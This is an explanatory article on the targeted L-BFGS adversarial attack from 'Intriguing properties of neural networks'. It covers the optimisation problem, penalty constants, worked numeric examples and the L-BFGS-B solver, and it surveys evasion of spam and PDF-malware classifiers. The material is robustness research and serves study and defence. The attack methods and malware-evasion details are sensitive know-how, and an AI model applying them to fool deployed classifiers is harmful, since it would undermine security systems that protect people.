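# The Targeted L-BFGS Attack on Neural Networks: How It Works and Why It Was an Early Benchmark for Robustness

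## Adversarial examples and the paper that introduced the attack

The L-BFGS attack slightly changes an image so that a neural network gives it a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and five co-authors described it in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. The attack is named after limited-memory BFGS, the numerical solver that finds the change. The changed image is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers who proposed defences against adversarial examples later used the attack as an early benchmark of robustness, a network's ability to keep its labels correct when an input changes a little.

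### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 brightness values between 0 and 255. Dividing each value by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. The picture is then a vector $x$, a point in 784-dimensional space, and all valid pictures lie in the box where every coordinate is between 0 and 1. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a point in 150,528-dimensional space.

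The classifier maps this vector to one of $k$ labels. In a deep neural network, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, explain, the map is a chain of functions, or layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one real number for each label. These numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_k$, are the logits, and the label with the largest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

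$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that label. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. If a network with three labels produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the losses are about 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41.

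Training lowers the average loss of the correct labels over many example images. Back-propagation applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One more step of the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an MNIST digit, this gradient is a list of 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel brightens.

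Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compare training a network with attacking it. In training, the images stay fixed and the program searches over the parameters $\theta$ (the weights and constants). An attack instead keeps $\theta$ fixed and searches for a small perturbation $r$ to the image $x$ that makes the loss of the correct label at $x + r$ as large as possible.

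The same notes use a linear model to show why such a search succeeds where random noise mostly fails. The model's score is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 weights of size 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 per pixel, the score rises by 0.784. If the shifts are in random directions instead, their effects largely cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.028, one twenty-eighth as much. Deep networks are not linear, but many are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that adversarial examples arise from this kind of accumulation over many pixels.

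### What the attacker wants and knows

The L-BFGS attack is targeted, meaning that it has to produce one particular wrong label. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. The terms vary across the literature. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, uses "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, and "error-specific" for attacks that aim at a particular label.

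Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe a simple targeted attack. Starting from the original image, the program computes the gradient of the target label's logit with respect to the pixels, moves the image a small step along that gradient, and repeats until the target label has the highest score. The step has to be small enough to keep the difference barely visible, but the method doesn't search for the smallest change that works. Szegedy's group did search for it, by posing the task as a minimisation.

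Both procedures are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST (2025)), defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and any defences. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST analyses white-box attacks mainly because they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

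### The paper of December 2013

According to Biggio and Roli, who draw on a talk by Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, Szegedy's group wanted to interpret and visualise what deep networks learn, not to break them. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, the changes they found were almost impossible to see.

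The paper makes two claims. The first is that random linear combinations of units in a network's upper layers are as interpretable as single units, which researchers had been interpreting one at a time. The paper concludes that meaning lies in the whole space of a layer's outputs rather than in single units.

The second claim, which made "Intriguing properties of neural networks" famous, is that several different networks misclassify images very close to the correctly classified ones they were made from. This contradicts the assumption that if a network classifies an image $x$ correctly, there is some radius around $x$ within which any $x + r$ still gets a high probability for the correct label. The assumption seems safe for pictures, since a tiny change in brightness does not turn a bus into an ostrich. The paper describes the mapping from inputs to outputs as "fairly discontinuous", which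 is loose wording. The layers of these networks are continuous functions, so their composition is continuous too, but the outputs can change very steeply in certain directions.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also showed that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled another, even one with a different architecture or different training data. This property, called transfer, made it hard to dismiss the perturbations as accidents of a single training run.

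"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offers a tentative explanation for how a network can do well on new test images and fail on images very close to them. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie near practically every test image, much as the rational numbers lie near every real number. The paper leaves open how often such inputs occur. Mądry and colleagues find the result less puzzling in hindsight. Standard training minimises the average loss over images drawn from some distribution and doesn't account for an adversary who picks the image, so on this view it was a mistake to expect networks to be robust to one.

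Serban and colleagues and NIST both credit the paper with the term "adversarial examples". The name "L-BFGS attack" came from later authors, once they had other attacks to compare it with. The paper names the solver, a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their valid range, but treats the procedure as a way of finding examples and does not name it.

Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples in the two years before their survey. Later, in 2024, ICLR named *Intriguing properties of neural networks* runner-up for its first Test of Time award. The programme chairs reviewed papers from 2013 and 2014 for the award, which went to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling. In its announcement, ICLR (2024) credits *Intriguing properties* with helping to start research both on attacks and on training networks to resist them.

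### Evasion attacks on other classifiers

The idea of deceiving a trained classifier was about a decade old by then. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could get past a linear filter, which gives each word a weight and adds them up. A spammer can get past such a filter by changing the few words with the largest weights, while keeping the message readable. Security researchers call this evasion because the attacker manipulates only the input to the trained classifier, not the training data. NIST traces evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, although that work dealt with errors that an adversary plants in the training data.

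For a time it seemed that nonlinear classifiers might be safer. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files against a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two classes. They called the robustness surprising and thought it came from the nonlinear transformation, which is hard to invert. Biggio and Roli's simpler explanation is that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for the nonlinear SVM.

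*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, describes an attack on classifiers that compute a score $g(x)$ and flag the input as malicious when the score is positive. The attack lowers $g$ step by step along its gradient while keeping the input within a fixed distance of the original. The paper mentions L-BFGS as a possible solver but uses plain gradient descent. In a demonstration on MNIST, the attack turned a "3" into an image that a linear SVM classified as a "7", though it only weakly resembled one.

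Their main experiment was on PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting about 100 keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so the attack could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. The attack did only slightly worse when the attacker could not see the classifier and had to train a substitute on 100 files.

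Small neural networks seemed much more robust in the same experiment. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the gradient of $g$ is close to zero and gradient descent stops after a few steps. Such regions can arise because the network's output passes through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the chain rule then multiplies the whole gradient by $g(1-g)$. This factor is 0.25 at $g = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $g = 0.9999$, which leaves the attack with almost no gradient to use. (Softmax probabilities saturate in a similar way, which is a good reason for the Oslo slides' advice to differentiate the logits.) When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the descent no longer stalled and evaded the networks far more often, so the apparent robustness had been largely a failure of the attack.

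NIST fairly credits the two groups of 2013 with discovering gradient-based attacks independently, but they were solving different problems. Biggio's group limited how far the input could move and made the error as confident as possible within that limit, reasoning that a designer could defeat an input that barely crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold. Szegedy's group chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio and Roli later argued that smallest changes are suited to analysing a classifier's sensitivity. For a security assessment, they prefer a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows.

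### Why the field needed a reference attack

In 2013 the usual measure of a classifier was its test error, the fraction of images outside its training set that it misclassified. This measure is limited because, as Mądry and Kolter point out in their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, systems in use receive inputs from distributions other than the one their training data came from. Two networks with the same test error can also differ widely in how much change to an input they tolerate, and no measure in common use at the time would have revealed the difference.

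When each group devised its own attack, a failed attack could mean either that the classifier was robust or that the attack was poor. The PDF experiments show how easily capable researchers could mistake a poor attack for a robust classifier. Biggio and Roli conclude that researchers should test different systems under the same worst-case assumptions. A reference attack, which researchers run by convention when they test a defence, partly meets that demand by making results comparable across papers, but it does not guarantee that the attack is strong enough. NIST describes a long record of defences that their developers tested against weak adversaries and that stronger attacks then broke.

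Szegedy's procedure was a natural candidate for a robustness benchmark. It needed only a trained network, its gradients and a solver already in wide use, and it applied to deep image classifiers, which drew most of the new interest. Each successful attack produced a perturbation whose size anyone could measure, so a group with a new defence could report whether the attack now had to change the image more than before.

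## The optimisation problem: the nearest image with a chosen label

The L-BFGS attack approximates the solution of a geometric problem: among all valid images to which a classifier gives a chosen label, find the one closest to the original image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, state it for a classifier $f$ that maps $m$ pixel values to one of $k$ labels. Given an image $x$ and a target label $l$, they look for the perturbation $r$ that solves

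$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_m^2}$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The last condition, the box constraint, keeps $x + r$ a valid picture, but it does not require the whole-number brightness levels that an image file stores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that most earlier work ignored rounding to these levels, which matters more as perturbations get smaller.

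Szegedy and colleagues write $D(x,l)$ for the resulting image $x + r$. If several images are equally close, $D(x,l)$ is an arbitrary one of them. If the classifier already gives $x$ the label $l$, the nearest such image is $x$ itself. (The paper prints this as $D(x, f(x)) = f(x)$, which must be a slip, since $D$ returns an image and $f(x)$ is a label.) The definition also needs a convention for images exactly on the boundary between two labels. If these did not count as having the target label, there would be no nearest target image, because another would always lie closer to the boundary. The examples below count them as successes.

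The paper calls computing $D(x,l)$ exactly a hard problem in general. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software package of attacks, describe finding the true minimum as close to impossible in any practical setting. The problem is also harder than the other common way of posing an attack, which fixes a radius $\varepsilon$ and looks for the worst image within it. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. With a fixed radius, the constraint concerns only $r$, so a program can take a gradient step and, if $r$ has become too long, shrink it back to length $\varepsilon$. In the nearest-image problem, the constraint concerns the network's prediction, and no equally simple correction returns an image to the region with the chosen label.

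### Why gradient methods cannot use the label constraint

The logits change smoothly as the pixels change, but the label stays the same until another logit overtakes the largest one, and then it jumps. The label's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A gradient method that used only the label would have no information at the original image about which way to move, or whether a small step had brought it closer to the target.

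The usual remedy is to replace the label with a quantity that varies continuously. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) does this with an inequality between logits. For a targeted attack, it would require the target's logit to be at least as large as every other logit. This describes the same set of images as the label constraint, and the difference between two logits has a useful gradient. For a deep network, though, the inequality is still highly nonlinear, and a solver that accepts only box constraints cannot handle it. Foolbox includes an attack that uses SLSQP, a solver that accepts nonlinear constraints, to minimise the length of $r$ while fixing the loss at a prescribed value. Other attacks replace the boundary with a flat approximation at each step.

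Szegedy and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy loss for the target label, $-\log p_l$, which is differentiable but only a proxy for the label itself. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees that $l$ is the winning label, because its probability is then above one half. A loss above $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of labels, rules this out, because the probability of $l$ is then below $1/k$ and some other label must have a higher one. With ten digits, this upper limit is about 2.30. Between the two limits, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels.

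### The penalty form

The penalty form follows from the exact problem in three steps. First, the condition $f(x+r) = l$ gives way to the condition that the loss be no more than some threshold. Next, the loss moves into the objective with a weight $C$, which gives $\|r\| + C \cdot \text{loss}(x+r, l)$. Finally, dividing by $C$ and writing $c = 1/C$ gives the version that Szegedy and colleagues print:

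$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Dividing an objective by a positive number does not change where its minimum lies, so the versions with $c$ and $C$ have the same solutions.

The constant $c$ sets how heavily distance counts against loss. If $c$ is very large, almost any movement adds more to the distance term than it removes from the loss, so the solution stays near $x$ and its label does not change. If $c$ is very small, the solution moves far past the boundary to reach a slightly lower loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that penalty methods in general do not guarantee a result that satisfies the original constraint. A program therefore has to check after each run whether $x + r$ has the label $l$.

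The penalty form finds the nearest image with a certain *loss*, while the exact problem asks for the nearest image with a certain *label*. To see why, suppose $r$ minimises the sum for some $c$. Any shorter perturbation within the box must then have a higher loss, because otherwise it would make the sum smaller. So no valid image with an equal or lower loss is closer to $x$ than $x + r$ is. This holds for any loss, convex or not, provided that the solver finds the true minimum.

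### A two-pixel example

The following numbers are derived from the definitions and do not come from an experiment. Take an image of two pixels, $x = (0.4, 0.3)$, and a linear classifier with two labels that assigns the target label when the score

$$z = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.4$$

is at least zero. The score is the target's logit minus the other logit, so the target has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and its cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, known as the logistic loss. For the original image $z = -1$, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

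The exact problem is easy to solve here because the boundary $z = 0$ is a straight line. The shortest path to it is perpendicular, in the direction of the weights $(3, 4)$, a vector of length 5. Moving a distance $d$ in this direction raises the score by $5d$, so raising the score by 1 takes a distance of 0.2. This gives $r = 0.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16)$ and the image $D(x,l) = (0.52, 0.46)$. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for a linear score with weights $w$, which is $r = -z(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$.

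The penalty form is easiest to solve with the squared length, $c\|r\|_2^2$. The gradient of the loss is always a multiple of $(3, 4)$, so the solution lies in the same direction as before and only the distance $d$ is unknown. It minimises $c d^2 + \log(1 + e^{1-5d})$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2cd = \frac{5}{1 + e^{5d-1}}$$

At the boundary $d = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 2.5, so the penalty solution lies on the boundary exactly when $c = 6.25$. With $c = 1$, the solution is at a distance of about 0.485, where the target has a probability of 0.81, but the perturbation is more than twice as long as necessary. With $c = 10$, the solution is at 0.143, where the score is still $-0.29$, so the attack fails.

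If the length is not squared, the left-hand side of the equation is $c$ instead of $2cd$. The table compares the distances for both versions.

| $c$ | Distance with $c\lVert r\rVert_2^2$ | Distance with $c\lVert r\rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.143 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
| 6.25 | 0.200 | 0 (fails) |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.119 (fails) |
| 2.5 | 0.336 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.477 |
| 0.1 | 0.866 | 0.922 |

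The box constraint played almost no part in this example, but for images with very bright or very dark pixels it can change the answer. Take $x = (0.4, 0.95)$ and the score $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 6$. The weights are the same and the score is again $-1$, so without the box the nearest target image would again be 0.2 away. That image is $(0.52, 1.11)$, however, and its second pixel is brighter than white. Simply cutting the pixel back to 1 doesn't work, because the score of $(0.52, 1)$ is $-0.44$. The second pixel can contribute only $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$ to the score, so the first has to contribute the other 0.8 and must rise by 0.267. The nearest valid target image is therefore about $(0.667, 1)$, at a distance of

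$$\sqrt{0.267^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.271$$

The best constant changes as well. With the squared length, the penalty solution now reaches the boundary at $c \approx 2.81$ instead of 6.25, although the weights and the starting score are the same. So even for a single linear classifier, no one value of $c$ suits every image. For neural networks the variation is far larger. When Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, the best constant ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across images, a factor of about 65,000. (That attack puts the constant on a loss computed from logits.)

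### The smallest constant or the largest

The nearest image comes from the largest $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for "the minimum $c > 0$" whose solution has the label $l$, which is backwards if taken literally. In their formula $c$ multiplies the size of the perturbation, and the table shows that as $c$ falls, the attack keeps succeeding but the distance grows. There is also no smallest successful value, since every positive $c$ below the critical one works. As $c$ approaches zero, the solution in the example moves to the all-white image $(1, 1)$, which has the lowest loss in the box and lies 0.92 from the original.

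For any loss, lowering $c$ never shortens the best perturbation, because it gives distance less weight relative to loss. Among the values of $c$ that produce the target label, the largest therefore gives the shortest perturbation.

The smallest constant is the right choice when the constant multiplies the loss. Tabacof and Valle (2016), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, minimise $\|r\| + C \cdot H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target label, and use the lowest feasible value of $C$. At $C = 0$ only distance counts, so the best perturbation is zero and the attack fails. As $C$ grows, the solution moves towards the target, and the first successful perturbation is the smallest. In the two-pixel example, the critical value is $C = 1/2.5 = 0.4$ with the plain length and $C = 1/6.25 = 0.16$ with the squared length. Carlini and Wagner also multiply the loss by the constant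 in their own attack, and they recommend the smallest value that succeeds.

When they described the search in *Intriguing properties*, its authors were probably thinking of a constant on the loss, although their formula puts it on the norm. The standard penalty method puts the weight on the penalty, here the loss, and the user raises it until the constraint holds. The paper also reports small distortions, so the program is unlikely to have pushed a constant on the norm towards zero.

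Later descriptions have inherited the confusion. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, print the formula with $c$ on the norm, but say that the attack tries increasingly large values of $c$ until it finds an adversarial example. With that formula, a search that fails at $c = 10$ would go on to larger values and fail at every one of them. Rony and colleagues (2018) similarly ask for a "sufficiently high" constant in both the L-BFGS attack and Carlini and Wagner's, although their formula for L-BFGS has the constant on the norm. Anyone who implements the attack from a published description should first check which term the constant multiplies. (How the program then searches for it is a matter for the next section.)

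### Squared and unsquared lengths

The original paper also doesn't specify which norm its penalty form uses. Its exact problem has $\|r\|_2$, but the penalty form has only $|r|$, and later papers interpret this differently. Wiyatno and colleagues and Tabacof and Valle use the Euclidean length. Carlini and Wagner square it in their account of the attack, as do Foolbox and the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, print the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, which gives a different attack. In the first two-pixel example, the successful perturbation with the smallest $L_\infty$ norm changes both pixels by 0.143, while the one with the smallest Euclidean length changes them by 0.12 and 0.16.

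In the exact problem, squaring makes no difference, because the shortest perturbation also has the smallest square. In the penalty form it changes which constant leads to which image. Suppose $r^*$, of length $d > 0$, minimises the sum with the plain length and some constant $c$. Then $r^*$ also minimises the sum with the squared length and the constant $c/(2d)$. The derivation rests on the inequality

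$$\|r\| \le \frac{\|r\|^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

which holds for every $r$ and is an equality when $\|r\| = d$. Replacing $c\|r\|$ with $c$ times the right-hand side therefore leaves the sum unchanged at $r^*$ and does not lower it anywhere else, so $r^*$ is still a minimum. The term $cd/2$ is constant and can be dropped. In the example, $c = 2.5$ and $d = 0.2$ give $2.5/0.4 = 6.25$, as in the table.

Switching to the squared length therefore keeps every nonzero solution, whatever the loss function. But a constant from one paper is meaningless in the other paper's formula unless the distance is also known.

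Squaring also has a practical advantage. The plain length has a kink at $r = 0$, where a search from the original image would naturally begin, so its gradient is undefined there. The kink also explains the zeros in the last column of the table. At the original image, moving a small distance $d$ towards the boundary lowers the loss by about $3.66d$, so for any $c$ above 3.66 even the first step raises the length term by more than it lowers the loss. The squared length has a gradient of zero at $r = 0$, so a small first step adds almost nothing to the length term, and the solution always differs at least slightly from the original image.

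### When the penalty form is exact

Szegedy and colleagues say their penalty method would give $D(x,l)$ exactly if the loss were convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is a convex function of the pixels, for any number of labels, so linear classifiers are a fair test of the claim.

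The claim holds with two labels. An image has the target label exactly when the target's probability is at least one half, which is when the loss is at most $\log 2$. The nearest image with the target label is therefore the nearest one with a loss of at most $\log 2$. With a convex loss and the squared length, the solution moves continuously as $c$ falls, so its loss is exactly $\log 2$ for some $c$, as long as some valid image has a loss below $\log 2$. This argument also holds with the box constraint. In the second example, the penalty form finds the nearest valid image, $(0.667, 1)$, at $c \approx 2.81$.

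With three or more labels the claim can fail, even for a linear classifier. If $w_j$ stands for the weights of label $j$, the loss falls fastest in the direction

$$\sum_{j \ne l} p_j\,(w_l - w_j)$$

Descending the cross-entropy gradient moves the image in a mixture of the directions that lead away from each non-target label, weighted by the labels' probabilities, even though the shortest path to the target region may involve only the label that is currently most probable.

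A second constructed example shows the size of the effect. Let $x = (0.4, 0.4)$, with three linear logits:

- 0 for the target label;
- $3 - 5x_1$ for the current label, which is 1 at the original image;
- $1.5 - 5x_2$ for a third label, which is $-0.5$ at the original image.

The target label is already more probable than the third label, so it only has to match the current one. Brightening the first pixel by 0.2 is enough, and the nearest target image is $(0.6, 0.4)$. Minimising the penalty form also brightens the second pixel, because this lowers the third label's probability. At the largest successful constant, the solution is about $(0.6, 0.481)$, at a distance of 0.216. The target's probability is 0.416 there and 0.384 at the nearest image, so the longer perturbation gives a lower loss, which the exact problem does not require. No other constant does better, because larger ones fail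 and smaller ones give longer perturbations.

An error of 8% is modest, but it contradicts the claim as stated, since the loss is convex and the minimisation is exact. The error comes from using cross-entropy as a substitute for the label. In this linear case, the images with the target label form a convex region bounded by straight lines, so a solver given the logit inequalities as constraints would find the distance of 0.2 exactly. A loss that depends only on the target's logit and the largest other logit, such as the one Carlini and Wagner later chose, also avoids the mixing.

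For neural networks, the paper claims only an approximation, because their losses are not convex. The solver may stop at a local minimum, an image that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. But even a perfect solver can miss the nearest image. Suppose that a network with two labels leaves only three images worth considering:

- the original, with a loss of 1.31;
- an image at a distance of 0.2 with a loss of 0.69, just inside the target region;
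- an image at a distance of 0.3 with a loss of 0.01.

With the plain length, the second image beats the first only if $c$ is below 3.1, and it beats the third only if $c$ is above 6.8. No constant satisfies both conditions, so the attack returns an image at a distance of 0.3 when 0.2 would have been enough. With the squared length, the two limits become 15.5 and 13.6, so the attack finds the second image with $c = 14$. Squaring does not always work, though. If the third image were at a distance of 0.25, the attack would miss the second image even with the squared length.

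Carlini and Wagner describe the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, meaning that their optimal solutions match for some constant. They require only a function that is zero or negative exactly when the image has the target label. The loss in the three-image example meets this requirement once $\log 2$ is subtracted from it, but no constant makes the solutions match with the plain length. Their claim is therefore too strong for an arbitrary function of this kind. It is much safer for a function that stops falling once the label has changed, like the one in their final attack, because the third image then has no advantage over the second.

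### Why Tabacof and Valle call the linear case nonconvex

Tabacof and Valle write that finding an adversarial image is a nonconvex problem even for a linear model. This seems to contradict the linear examples above, but their general formulation is untargeted, meaning it accepts any wrong label, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fix the target label.

A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. For a linear classifier, the images with one particular label form a convex region, whether or not that label is correct. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region of the current label as a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. An untargeted attack has to find the nearest point outside that region, and the outside is generally not convex. Suppose a linear classifier labels a single pixel dark below 0.4, medium from 0.4 to 0.6 and bright above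 0.6. If "medium" is the correct label, the values 0.3 and 0.7 are both adversarial, but the classifier labels their midpoint, 0.5, correctly. With only two labels, the outside is also convex, because it is the region of the one other label.

In the linear case this kind of nonconvexity is easy to deal with. One can solve the convex targeted problem for each wrong label in turn and keep the closest result. If the box constraint doesn't bind, there is no need for a solver at all, since the distance to the nearest face is

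$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{|z_j - z_y|}{\|w_j - w_y\|_2}$$

where $y$ is the current label and $z_j$ and $w_j$ are the logit and weights of label $j$. Carlini and Wagner make a similar point about networks. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for trying every target and taking the closest result.

Trying every target takes a lot of computation when a dataset has many labels. The competition version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 labels, so each image would need 999 separate attacks. Tabacof and Valle judged this to be too much computation and drew the target labels at random instead. In their experiments, they therefore solved essentially the same targeted problem as Szegedy and colleagues. That problem was also nonconvex for their deep networks, because the networks are nonlinear.

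## The solver: L-BFGS-B and the search for the constant

The attack consists of two nested searches. The inner search, by the solver L-BFGS-B, minimises the penalty form for a fixed constant. The outer search looks for the constant that gives the shortest successful perturbation. With the constant $C$ on the loss and the squared length, the inner search minimises

$$F(r) = \|r\|_2^2 + C \cdot \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

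while keeping $x + r$ in the box. A forward pass through the network gives $F$, and a backward pass gives its gradient $g$ with respect to the $n$ pixel values.

### Newton's method

The gradient gives the direction in which $F$ falls fastest, but not how far to move. Newton's method works out the distance from the second derivatives, which form an $n \times n$ matrix called the Hessian, $H$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the gradient changes as pixel $j$ brightens. For a small move $p$,

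$$F(r+p) \approx F(r) + g^T p + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p^T H p$$

If this approximation curves upwards in every direction, its lowest point is at $p = -H^{-1}g$. Newton's method moves there, recomputes $g$ and $H$, and repeats.

In the first two-pixel example, all movement is along the line perpendicular to the boundary, so the gradient and the Hessian reduce to one slope and one curvature. With $C = 0.16$, the slope at the original image is $-0.585$ and the curvature is 2.786. The first Newton step therefore has length $0.585/2.786 = 0.210$, and the second ends at the correct distance, 0.200.

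For photographs, the Hessian is far too large. OverFeat, one of the networks that Tabacof and Valle attacked, takes images of 221 × 221 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 146,523 numbers. The Hessian would have about $2.1 \times 10^{10}$ entries and take up 172 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Symmetry halves the storage, but the program would still have to compute the entries and solve a system of 146,523 equations at every step.

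### Estimating curvature from gradients

BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, who each published it in 1970, replaces the Hessian with an estimate $B$ built from gradients alone. After each step, the program records the step itself, $s_k = r_{k+1} - r_k$, and the change in the gradient, $y_k = g_{k+1} - g_k$. If $F$ were exactly quadratic, $y_k$ would equal $Hs_k$, so BFGS requires the new estimate to satisfy $B_{k+1}s_k = y_k$. It gets there by correcting the old one:

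$$B_{k+1} = B_k - \frac{B_k s_k s_k^T B_k}{s_k^T B_k s_k} + \frac{y_k y_k^T}{y_k^T s_k}$$

The first correction removes the old curvature along the step, and the second adds the observed curvature. As long as $s_k^T y_k$ is positive, the estimate still curves upwards in every direction, and the next step points downhill.

The two-pixel example needs only a few such steps. BFGS usually starts with the identity matrix, so its first step is $-g$, with a length of 0.585. This step is too long, because $F$ rises from 0.210 to 0.364. Halving it brings the image to a distance of 0.292, where $F$ is 0.164 and the slope is 0.276. The slope has changed by 0.861 over that distance, so the estimated curvature is 2.94. The next step is $-0.276/2.94 = -0.094$, to a distance of 0.199, and the one after that ends at 0.200. BFGS takes one more step than Newton's method here, but needs no second derivatives.

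### The limited-memory version

BFGS still stores an $n \times n$ matrix. Limited-memory BFGS, or L-BFGS, stores only the last $m$ pairs $(s_i, y_i)$, without forming the matrix. For OverFeat, fifteen pairs take $2 \times 15 \times 146{,}523 \approx 4.4$ million numbers, or 35 megabytes, about 4,900 times less than the full Hessian. According to comments in the 2011 L-BFGS-B code, which the chemistry package CP2K includes, the total with working space is $2mn + 5n + 11m^2 + 8m$ numbers, or 5.1 million here. The full matrix for an MNIST digit has only 614,656 entries, so the memory saving matters mainly for photographs.

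The standard way to get a search direction from the pairs uses two loops. Write $\rho_i = 1/(y_i^T s_i)$.

1. Set $q = g$. Going from the newest pair to the oldest, compute $a_i = \rho_i s_i^T q$ and subtract $a_i y_i$ from $q$.
2. Set $z = \gamma q$, where $\gamma = s^T y / y^T y$ for the newest pair. This number is a rough estimate of the inverse curvature.
3. Going from the oldest pair to the newest, compute $b_i = \rho_i y_i^T z$ and add $(a_i - b_i)\,s_i$ to $z$.
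4. Use $-z$ as the search direction.

With a single pair and all movement on one line, the first loop reduces $q$ to zero, and the second returns the gradient divided by the estimated curvature, as in the example above. Each pair requires about $4n$ multiplications, so 15 pairs for OverFeat require 8.8 million. A forward pass through a network of that size takes billions, so the solver's arithmetic hardly affects the running time.

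Tabacof and Valle chose a solver of this kind because an attack has relatively few variables, at most 146,523 in their experiments, whereas training can involve hundreds of millions. The solver also benefits from exact gradients, which an attack can compute. Training usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of images, so the difference between two estimates is partly noise and a poor guide to curvature.

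The drawback is a crude estimate of the curvature. Fifteen pairs can describe at most 30 of the 146,523 directions, and the estimate uses one common value for all the others. As a result, the solver can need many extra steps.

### Keeping pixels within their range

Plain L-BFGS has no way to keep a pixel between 0 and 1. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal added support for bounds in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, and the "B" in L-BFGS-B stands for those bounds. The 1995 journal version has Ciyou Zhu as a fourth author.

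1. Build the quadratic approximation from $F$, $g$ and the stored pairs.
2. Follow the direction of steepest descent from the current image. When a pixel reaches its bound, hold it there and let the others continue. Stop at the first point where the approximation no longer falls, called the generalised Cauchy point, and fix every pixel that is at a bound there.
3. Minimise the approximation over the free pixels, ignoring their bounds at first. If the result lies outside the box, shorten the move until it fits.
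4. Search along the line from the current image to this result. Try the full step first, and shorten it until $F$ falls by at least a small fraction ($10^{-4}$) of what the slope predicts.
5. Compute the gradient at the new image, store the new pair and, if memory is full, drop the oldest.

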